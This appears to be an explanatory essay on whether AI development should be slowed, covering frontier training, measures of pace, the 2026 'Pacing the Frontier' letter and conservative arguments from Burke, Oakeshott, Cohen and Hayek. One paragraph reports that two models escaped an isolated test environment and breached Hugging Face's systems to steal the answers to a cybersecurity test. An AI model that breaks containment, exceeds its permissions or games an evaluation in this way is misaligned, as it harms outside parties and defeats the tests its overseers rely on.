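# Should prudence limit the pace of AI development? The case for deliberate limits on progress

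## What does it mean to limit the pace of AI?

Limiting the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) means making frontier models, or their effects, advance more slowly than they would under competition alone. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models, and each is under pressure to finish its next one before its rivals do. Conservatives wary of rapid change have argued for limits, as have precautionary thinkers, who favour restraint where the possible harm is grave. Since 2026, some leaders of these companies have joined them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Opponents reply that delay also harms people, that a slowdown would let less careful developers take the lead, or that nobody could enforce one.

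Because of how companies make AI models, a rule can slow one part of AI development without slowing the others.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Work begins with pretraining. Engineers run a program through a very large body of text and code. The program guesses each next fragment, called a token, and the training procedure keeps adjusting the program's internal numbers so that its guesses improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The score for this stage is pretraining loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over text that they kept out of the training. A loss of 0.69 means that the model is about as unsure, on average, as a person choosing between two equally likely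 options. Lower is better. (Log-perplexity is another name for the same number.)

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, therefore happens at this stage.

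Staff and sometimes outside evaluators then test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, though much testing also happens during training. The tests themselves carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

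An AI company's staff usually use a new model before the public does, and much of that use goes into building the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for every workday of human labour. Public release comes last and may happen in stages. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 because US officials were worried about the model, and it released the model in tiers with restricted access.

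### Four kinds of pace

People who talk about the pace of AI may mean the growth of computing power, capability, deployment or social change.

Computing power is the easiest of these to count. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a rough measure of the model's scale, and a government could in principle cap it. But companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With compute held fixed, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times more efficient in 2025 than in 2019. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards and the tests fairly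 easy, so the exact figure may not hold for the largest models. The trend is harder to doubt, and it means that a fixed cap on compute would limit capability less each year.

Most advocates of limits care about capability, which also has no single measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved a great deal. A law that froze pretraining over that period would have stopped very little of this progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many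 planned AI laws assumed that capability comes from scaling up pretraining. Caputo also thought pretraining might be hitting a wall, which the events of 2026 have contradicted, but the warning about the laws did not depend on that.

Even inside one company, a restriction on one activity can push effort into another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers devoted to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. Their use of other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. One week at one company is thin evidence, but OpenAI concluded from it that computing power is valuable and flexible, and that people who debate the pace of AI should also ask what happens to the chips a new rule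 frees up.

Deployment is the spread of models into use. A government can hold back a release while the company goes on using the model internally, and the prototype in the Hugging Face breach did its damage without being released to customers. Social change may lag further behind. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how daily life "just kept going" after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person. If every company stopped training tomorrow, employers and schools would still spend years adapting to the models already on sale. Slower releases therefore do little to protect against an uncontrollable system, and a cap on training would take a long time to ease upheaval at work.

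### Five words for going slower

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees of AI companies in July 2026, called on governments to develop the means to do this.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to some kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. For example, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, but it continued other research.

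A *moratorium* is a pause imposed by law or agreement. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not quickly pause on their own.

A *prohibition* is a ban on building a kind of AI, with no end date. The Statement on Superintelligence called for one in October 2025, covering AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. The term is not used consistently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used "moratorium" in its headline about the statement, although the statement itself uses "prohibition" and sets conditions for lifting the ban but no date.

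A *speed limit* caps how much capability or scale may grow in a given time, or requires a wait between steps. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a version in which companies would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their loss per token, so comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic appear closer to any common limit than it is. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought a limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

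### Recursive self-improvement and the pace in late 2026

Most of the recent urgency comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does that work better. As long as people do the research, their number and skill limit its pace. Once AI does it, each advance adds to the capacity for further research. If one generation of models took a year to build and every generation halved the time needed for the next, all the later generations would fit into the second year.

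In a real laboratory such as OpenAI, researchers have to design an improvement, write the tests and infrastructure for it, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and fit the result into a large training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. As AI takes over some of these tasks, the ones it does badly take up more of people's time and become the new bottleneck. Computing power may also become a tighter constraint. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also said that it had built an "automated research intern", was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

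Two measurements give an idea of the current pace, and they track different things.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reported how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from greater ability.

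*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, all scored on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The cause of the break is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. On that reading, the steep line shows a company catching up and need not involve AI speeding up its own development. It is also unclear what the fall in loss means for capability, because two broad capability indexes show no matching break. METR researchers' tentative explanation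 is that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens of output, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The measured acceleration in loss is very large, but it does not establish a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

Computing power is growing as well. In September 2026 OpenAI noted that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, which may help explain why each of its experimenters was running more experiments than before.

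### From relinquishment to "Pacing the Frontier"

Calls for limits on technology predate current AI. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He set no end date for this restraint.

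In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, made a much narrower request. Its open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign. Later that year the heads of all the major AI companies signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, but it did not call for restrictions.

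The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described it, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right.

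"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and this time the signatories worked at the frontier labs. They wrote that AI capability might soon exceed people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks this restraint explains the letter's reach, because people could sign without agreeing on how serious the danger is or whether it is time to act.

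The letter had 1,224 signatories a day after publication and more than 1,300 by August 4, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who backed the letter. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

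Support varied by company, however. By one early tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. In a copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) preserved in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 entries are anonymous.

The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Carroll's colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that the laboratories design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*,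 Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway, believing that a planned response would be better than a panicked one during a crisis.

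## Why does conservative thought distrust rapid change?

Most employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were worried that AI would advance faster than humans could control it. Conservative philosophers have older reasons for wanting slow change, and many of these would hold even if AI worked exactly as its makers intend. The magazine Compact calls AI "the ultimate devil you don't know", but notes that the US politician who wants to pause it, Bernie Sanders, is a socialist.

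Conservatives often conflate three arguments that support different policies: nobody knows enough to redesign a society, anyone who proposes a change should have to show its benefit, and some things are worth keeping even when a better replacement exists.

### Limited knowledge

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Irish-born politician Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for designing a state from first principles. He wrote that the science of building or reforming a commonwealth is "not to be taught a priori" and takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. Burke suspected that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and thought people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages".

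An institution can hold knowledge that none of its members has. When an arrangement goes wrong, people adjust it, and the adjustment stays in place long after everyone has forgotten the reason. An office rule that two people must sign every large payment may go back to a fraud that no current employee remembers.

The English writer G. K. Chesterton illustrated this idea most famously in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain why somebody put it there. After that, the fence may well come down. Chesterton's rule protects a fence only while nobody understands its purpose, so it is narrower than many people who cite it suppose.

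The argument runs as follows:

1. Long-lived institutions contain lessons from many people's trial and error, and nobody has written most of these lessons down.
2. Anyone who replaces such an institution all at once will therefore miss some of what it does.
3. Gradual, reversible changes bring these mistakes to light while people can still correct them.
4. So reform should go in steps small enough to observe and undo.

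Conservative distrust of rapid change does not rule out reform. Burke praised inheritance as a principle of conservation that leaves room for improvement. *The Useful Cobbler*, a study of his politics, quotes his 1777 remark to the American colonists that the British constitution had "admitted innumerable improvements".

Suppose a law firm gives its junior lawyers' work to AI agents, and the contracts are just as good. Junior lawyers used to become senior ones by drafting contracts, and the firm may not notice for ten years that it has stopped training them. If only a few firms switch at first, the others can learn from them, but if the whole profession switches within eighteen months, no firm will still be training lawyers the old way for the rest to copy. Burke thought observers of the French Revolution should suspend judgement "until the first effervescence is a little subsided". Nobody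 can do this when new AI models arrive every few months, because each generation brings further changes before the effects of the last have settled.

The argument from limited knowledge mainly supports slowing deployment and social change, because training a model doesn't by itself displace any institution. The case changes if the model might escape its developers' control, since the third premise assumes that people can undo a step that goes wrong. If they can't, even a small step needs much stronger evidence.

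Burke's own use of the argument shows its main weakness. He defended hereditary wealth and a legislative chamber of hereditary peers, but an institution can also last because it serves the people who run it, so its age is only weak evidence of its value. A modern reply to Burke is that a model trained on centuries of text draws on more of his "general bank" than any statesman could. That is true of the written part, but the law firm's problem was with knowledge that nobody had written down.

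### The burden of proof

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described conservatism as a disposition more than a creed. His 1956 essay "On Being Conservative" describes a person who likes what is familiar and tested, and who prefers "fact to mystery, the actual to the possible" (quoted in Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher*). Such a person feels the loss of familiar things more sharply than the excitement of new ones.

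*Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d* (Pollack, 2009) quotes Oakeshott's argument that any innovation is certain to change more than its author intended and to bring both gains and losses, which will not fall equally on everyone. The benefits may be larger than planned, or changes for the worse may cancel them out.

1. Every innovation takes away something that people already use or enjoy, so some loss is certain.
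2. Its gain lies in the future and is only possible.
3. Someone who asks others to accept a certain loss for a possible gain owes them evidence that the exchange is a good one.
4. So the innovator must show that the change will probably be beneficial on the whole.

Oakeshott preferred innovations that grow out of an existing situation to those imposed on it, and cures for specific defects to schemes for general improvement. He also favoured a slow pace, with pauses to look at the consequences and adjust.

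Work offers a simple example of why slow change is easier to absorb. If careers last 35 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age, nearly 3 percent of them retire each year. The occupation can shrink at that rate without layoffs. If it shrinks by half in two years, retirement accounts for only about 6 of the 50 percentage points, and everyone else who leaves has to find other work in mid-career.

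For AI, the rule mostly shifts the burden of proof. In most places a company may train and release a model unless somebody can show that it will do harm. Under Oakeshott's rule the company would first have to show that people can expect the model to do more good than harm, though not that it is safe beyond doubt. Hans Jonas set a much harsher standard, under which the worse forecast takes priority when a technology threatens humanity's survival.

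The rule that an innovator must show a change to be beneficial "on the whole" does not settle whether to limit AI development. If a change brings a certain loss *L* and has a probability *p* of bringing a gain *G*, an innovator who cares only about expected benefit must show that *pG* is greater than *L*. A new AI system for finding cancers could pass easily, even though some radiologists would certainly lose work they enjoy. A plan to build superintelligence would have more trouble, because nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* and the calculation must include people who never agreed to take part.

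Oakeshott also offers only limited support for state efforts to steer technology. He compared governing to umpiring, which means enforcing the rules of the game without playing in it, and he saw nothing inconsistent in being conservative about government and radical about almost everything else. His caution applies most directly where AI would change the rules themselves, for example by taking over decisions in courts, policing or elections. It gives a government much less reason to decide how quickly a company may improve a coding assistant.

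### Existing value

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing philosopher who wrote mainly about Marx and equality, defended one conservative attitude near the end of his life. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes it as a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Unlike Burke and Oakeshott, he does not base his case on people's ignorance, since the bias applies even when everyone knows that the replacement would be better.

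Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor could break up the statue and use its uniquely rare material to carve an *Eve* that everybody agreed was more beautiful. Cohen would keep *David* for what he called its particular value, which is its value as the particular thing it is. Someone willing to make the exchange values the statue only as a container for beauty. Personal value comes from a person's relationship with a thing. For example, a bride keeps her wedding dress, although she could buy a finer one, because she was married in it.

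Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything. McPherson builds on that idea in *Existential Conservatism* and defends an appreciative stance towards the given world, which a person can take without joining the political right.

The argument can be stated in this way:

1. Some existing things have value as the particular things they are, or through their relationships with people.
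2. Replacing them destroys this value, even if the replacement is better in every other respect.
3. So people have a reason to keep such things unless the improvement is large enough to outweigh the loss.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's essay appeared, puts the last step into a formula. Let *x* and *y* be the intrinsic values of the existing thing and its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets from the bias. Replacement is right only if

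*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If a thing is worth 100 and the bias toward keeping it adds 20, a replacement worth 110 should not displace it, but one worth 130 should. Cohen accepted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", because it sometimes means giving up the extra 10 in value. He also held that justice always overrides the bias. He thought people should lament what they have lost even when they were right to replace it.

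Cohen argued that All Souls College in Oxford should not change in ways that would make it better at promoting research if this destroyed the college's identity. A university that replaced its scholars with AI researchers might publish far more papers, and better ones, but on Cohen's view it would still have lost something that no number of papers could replace. The same would be true of a village school replaced by an AI tutor, or a friendship replaced by an AI companion, even if the AI did the job better.

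Cohen concludes that we should refuse to replace certain things, which is different from replacing them more slowly. Pugh and colleagues imagine a glass tower in the middle of All Souls. Building it very slowly would not make it fit in, while electricians could wire the college in a week without harming its identity. They allow that some radical changes may be impossible to make respectfully at speed, and to that extent Cohen's argument indirectly supports pacing.

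Bader's objections weaken even this support. Once a replacement exists, the bias towards existing things applies to it too. People who ought to regret the coming of AI teachers would then have reason to be glad of it afterwards, or at least not to mind, and it is hard to see why the earlier attitude should count for more. Bader also argues that on Cohen's view nobody need regret the loss of a thing that will be replaced whatever anyone does, and he finds it unclear whether cherishing such a thing would even commit people to delaying its end. If machine research will replace human research in any case, then, Cohen's principle gives no clear reason to prefer 2040 to 2030. Bader also wonders whether there should be an opposite bias against existing bad things. If so, the diseases that AI might cure would be a conservative reason for haste.

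Other philosophers have tried to keep Cohen's insight and drop the troublesome theory. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* concludes that most of the cases fail to support Cohen's thesis over its rivals, but finds one that does. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to things and that severing the attachment hurts. Quigley's version fits the debate about pace best because attachments form and fade over years. A slow transition lets many people keep what they love for as long as they need it, while their children grow up attached to something else.

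Some alignment researchers with conservative views apply this thinking to the design of AI itself. They object to plans which assume that people's values will converge, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. They think conflict between values is part of what gives life meaning, and that an AI that removed every limit and disappointment would also remove discipline and loyalty. They would rather have AI help communities uphold their norms and manage their disputes. They compare conservatives to parents, who may refuse a request a hundred times but lose the argument permanently by agreeing once. After smartphones became normal for ten-year-olds, a single family could hardly bring back the old rule against them.

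Critics answered that the proposal ignores economics, because communities that keep their old norms will lose wealth and influence to those that let AI remake them, whatever people believe about the meaning of life. One critic saw only a few ways to avoid this: powerful AI might not arrive soon, regulators might slow it so that society could settle before each new leap, or a single worldwide power might enforce the old norms. Another pointed out that people tolerate disagreement today partly because they depend on one another, and that powerful AI could end this dependence. Defenders of Yudkowsky's idea replied that it would apply only where people's considered wishes agree, so it need not erase conflict. Others thought the discussion premature, because companies will first build AI that follows their own instructions.

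The conservative researchers conceded that the present course would probably preserve nobody's values. They said they were still working out what future to want and had no plan yet for reaching it. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the economic objection. Slower, regulated development is the only one of the critic's ways around that objection that is both within people's power and compatible with the local variety these conservatives want to protect. Their vision therefore seems to require limiting the pace of development first.

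### Prudence as practical wisdom

The older meaning of prudence is wider than the everyday sense of being careful. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes *phronesis*, translated as "prudence" or "practical wisdom", as the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life and to act on the result. It takes experience because it deals with particular situations that no general rule can settle. This is why, he observes, young people can be excellent mathematicians but are not practically wise. He also distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad.

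The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted this account in his *Summa Theologiae* and divided prudence into three steps, which are taking counsel, judging what to do, and commanding it. He considered command the chief step, because prudence fails if it never leads to action. He counted caution as one part of prudence, along with foresight, memory, a willingness to learn from others, and quickness to see the right course in unexpected situations. The corresponding vices include both haste and delay, since a precipitate person skips taking counsel and a negligent one is slow to carry out what reason has already decided.

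Aristotle quotes a popular saying that one should deliberate slowly and then act quickly. Applied to AI, this can mean that a government might reasonably want frontier models to arrive more slowly and the means of inspecting them to arrive much sooner. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI prudently acted fast and halted part of its training. Even Burke allowed that "an irregular, convulsive movement" may be necessary against a disease that is itself irregular and convulsive.

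Decision-makers therefore need prudence to apply the arguments about knowledge, proof and value, but prudence does not favour any particular speed. Outsiders can use Aquinas's list to check claims of prudence, which might otherwise seem empty because everyone calls their own policy prudent. They can find out whether a company consulted people with relevant experience before a launch, or whether a government that demanded more time used it.

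### The reversal test

A more modern suspicion is that conservative arguments only disguise a preference for the familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred the service they had, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred the service they had, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

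Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Suppose a proposal would increase some quantity, and a person thinks that an increase would be bad but doesn't think that a decrease would be good. This person believes that the present amount is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most values of most quantities are not local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were, and the person has to explain why it is. If they can't, status quo bias is the likely explanation.

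Bostrom and Ord wrote about raising human intelligence, but their reversal test also applies to AI. Someone who opposes models more capable than today's owes an explanation if they would also hate to go back to the models of 2023, but not if they would happily go back. Bostrom and Ord make much the same exception for the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children's traits.

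When the quantity is the *pace* of AI, the burden of explanation shifts to people who oppose both a slowdown and a public programme to speed AI up, because they are defending the present pace. Supporters of a slowdown think a lower pace would be better. Those who defend the present pace may answer that competition has found the right one, but competition rewards a company for being first even when some of the harm falls on people who are not its customers.

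Conservatives who do defend present arrangements have several replies, some of which Bostrom and Ord anticipate. One is that the transition itself may be disruptive, which is why the United States is reluctant to adopt the metric system. Bostrom and Ord object that in the case of intelligence the disruption happens once, while the benefits are permanent. For AI, though, the amount of disruption depends heavily on speed, as the example of the shrinking occupation showed. A slower transition can bring the same permanent benefits with less disruption, but people miss out on what they would have enjoyed in the meantime.

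A conservative may also point to risk, but Bostrom and Ord have a good answer: uncertainty covers unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music or medicine. Uncertainty alone favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. Oakeshott's rule about the burden of proof therefore needs further support, either from evidence about the particular technology or from the fact that irreversible losses are especially bad.

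Cohen's defenders can reply that partiality to existing things need not be a mistake. A family that keeps its slow old dog when a friend offers a livelier puppy has not miscalculated. Bostrom and Ord partly agree. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about 90 percent declined to swap. They accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) goes further and bases the reason to conserve on particular properties of the things, so the charge of status quo bias does not apply. O'Hara, who defines conservatism by its scepticism, argues that a bias towards the status quo is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a conservative.

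Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Superintelligence would be about as large a change as anyone has proposed, so the test is better at exposing poorly reasoned objections to next year's model than at settling whether to build superintelligence.

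Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with transition costs and risk. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and people take a permanent therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical disappears. Nobody would now poison the water to stop people from becoming cleverer. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would therefore have been a good idea even without the chemical.

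A similar test works for the pace of AI. Suppose a breakthrough would double the speed of progress, and governments impose a cap to keep the old speed. Later the breakthrough's effect wears off, and under the cap progress would fall below its old speed. Anyone who would still keep the cap has a strong reason to want one even without the breakthrough. Anyone who would lift it must have some other reason for preferring the old speed, such as a belief that institutions could just about keep up with it. The test doesn't apply to the many people who would refuse to impose the cap in the first place.

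### A status quo that is already moving

Bostrom and Ord's stories depend on two meanings of "status quo", the present state of affairs and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. These are the same for a statue but differ greatly for AI, especially since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026. A person who wants to keep things as they are might mean keeping today's models, which requires a halt, last year's pace, which requires a speed limit, or this year's pace, which requires no action.

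The objection can also be made from history. Industry and trade have been changing work, family life and manners for two and a half centuries, and each time conservatives complained but later came to like the results. If rapid change is itself a tradition, respect for tradition would favor letting it continue.

Burke faced the same difficulty in 1790. By the time he wrote, the revolution was the status quo in France, but he did not think this was a reason to continue it. The argument from limited knowledge protects arrangements that have proved themselves in use, such as courts and schools, so it does not protect a rate of change that began ten months ago. Cohen's argument does not protect it either, since hardly anybody cherishes a rate of change. Burke called society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. On this view the living are trustees, and a trustee can't excuse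 neglect by saying that the property was already deteriorating.

The logic of this reply seems right to me, but conservatives who use it can no longer object to change as such. They have to say which things are worth keeping and how faster AI development endangers them, and they may well disagree with one another on both points.

### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek shared the conservative respect for institutions that nobody designed. In *Why I am Not a Conservative* (1960), he grants that where institutions and public policy change too rapidly, "the case for caution and slow process is indeed strong". Sunstein, in *On Being A Conservative*, therefore sees Hayek as a supporter of gradual reform who rejected William F. Buckley's wish to stand "athwart history, yelling Stop".

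Hayek's "decisive objection" to conservatism was that it offers no alternative direction. Conservatives can slow change, but they still end up where others lead, only later. He also accused them of using government to limit the rate of change "to whatever appeals to the more timid mind". Free people and markets adapt to new conditions in ways nobody can foresee, and Hayek thought conservatives lacked the courage to let them. He most disliked their habit of rejecting well-established knowledge because its consequences were unwelcome.

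Much of this follows from Burke's premise that no single mind knows enough to redesign society. If that is true, no regulator knows enough to choose the correct speed for AI. An official who delays a model can see the accident that might have happened, but not the thousands of small uses people would have found for it. This is a very good argument against a detailed government timetable for AI progress.

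Conservatives can answer that frontier AI is a poor example of undesigned growth. A few companies decide what to build, and OpenAI has published a target date for an automated AI researcher. Hayek's followers may reply that millions of customers still decide what to do with the results. That is true of products on sale, but no customer has chosen a system that a company uses internally to build its successor, and such a system could affect people who never buy anything from the company.

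Hayek's concession also supports the conservative side. Markets adjust within a framework of property, contract, liability and courts, and he accepted slow change in these institutions. If AI agents can sign contracts and cause damage faster than courts can respond, legislators will have to rewrite the framework in a hurry. Slower AI development would then protect the gradual growth of law that Hayek valued. Slowing down is also more useful than he allowed when people are still learning to direct a technology, because it gives alignment research time even if the direction of development stays the same.

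The remaining disagreement is about power. Hayek complained that conservatives worry more about who holds authority than about how to limit it. An international body that could inspect every large data centre would itself be a major innovation. It would be sure to reduce freedom and privacy but might not improve safety, so by Oakeshott's rule its advocates carry the burden of proof just as AI companies do. By Burke's reasoning, they should start with something small that a later government can repeal. But small, repealable rules may be too weak to stop an irreversible change, and Hayek thought conservatism "may often be a useful practical maxim" but could not guide long-range developments. A conservative has reason to accept a powerful regulator if they think superintelligence would be harder to undo, and otherwise has reason to refuse it.

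## Why do conservatives disagree about slowing AI?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capability. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, replied, "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Two days later, US President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. That same week, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington alongside Bernie Sanders (Nicastro, 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*).

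Conservatives on both sides can quote Burke and Oakeshott. They disagree about what AI puts at risk and whether a government with the power to slow it would be more dangerous than AI itself.

### Restraint to protect community and work

Brad Littlejohn of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a religious conservative think tank, supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. In *Let's put AI on pause* (2023) he writes that the pace of change matters "every bit as much as its direction". Sensible leaders of a church or school introduce even urgent changes slowly, so that people have time to adapt. This partly answers Hayek, who complained that conservatives only delay changes that others have chosen. Littlejohn grants that continued innovation may be inevitable, but delay may leave a community better prepared for it.

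His other argument is that chatbots can't take responsibility for their advice. He describes a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A psychologist whose bad advice led to a suicide could lose their licence and try to make amends, but a chatbot can do neither. Littlejohn therefore wants people to decide how they will govern AI before its developers make the next major advance. This gives a pause a purpose and a natural end, but it doesn't show that training has to stop in the meantime. Legislators could make the company liable while training continues, much as a carmaker is liable for faulty brakes.

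A 2023 essay in Compact goes much further, proposing an indefinite ban on advanced AI across many industries as part of a "politics of technology" that puts citizens' livelihoods first. Political leaders would set the threshold for the ban after consulting experts, and more general, generative and human-like systems would face tighter restrictions on their use. Existing data analysis and specialised AI in laboratories and factories could continue, and the armed forces could keep pace with foreign rivals. The essay concedes that this might lower productivity but holds that mass displacement would be much worse.

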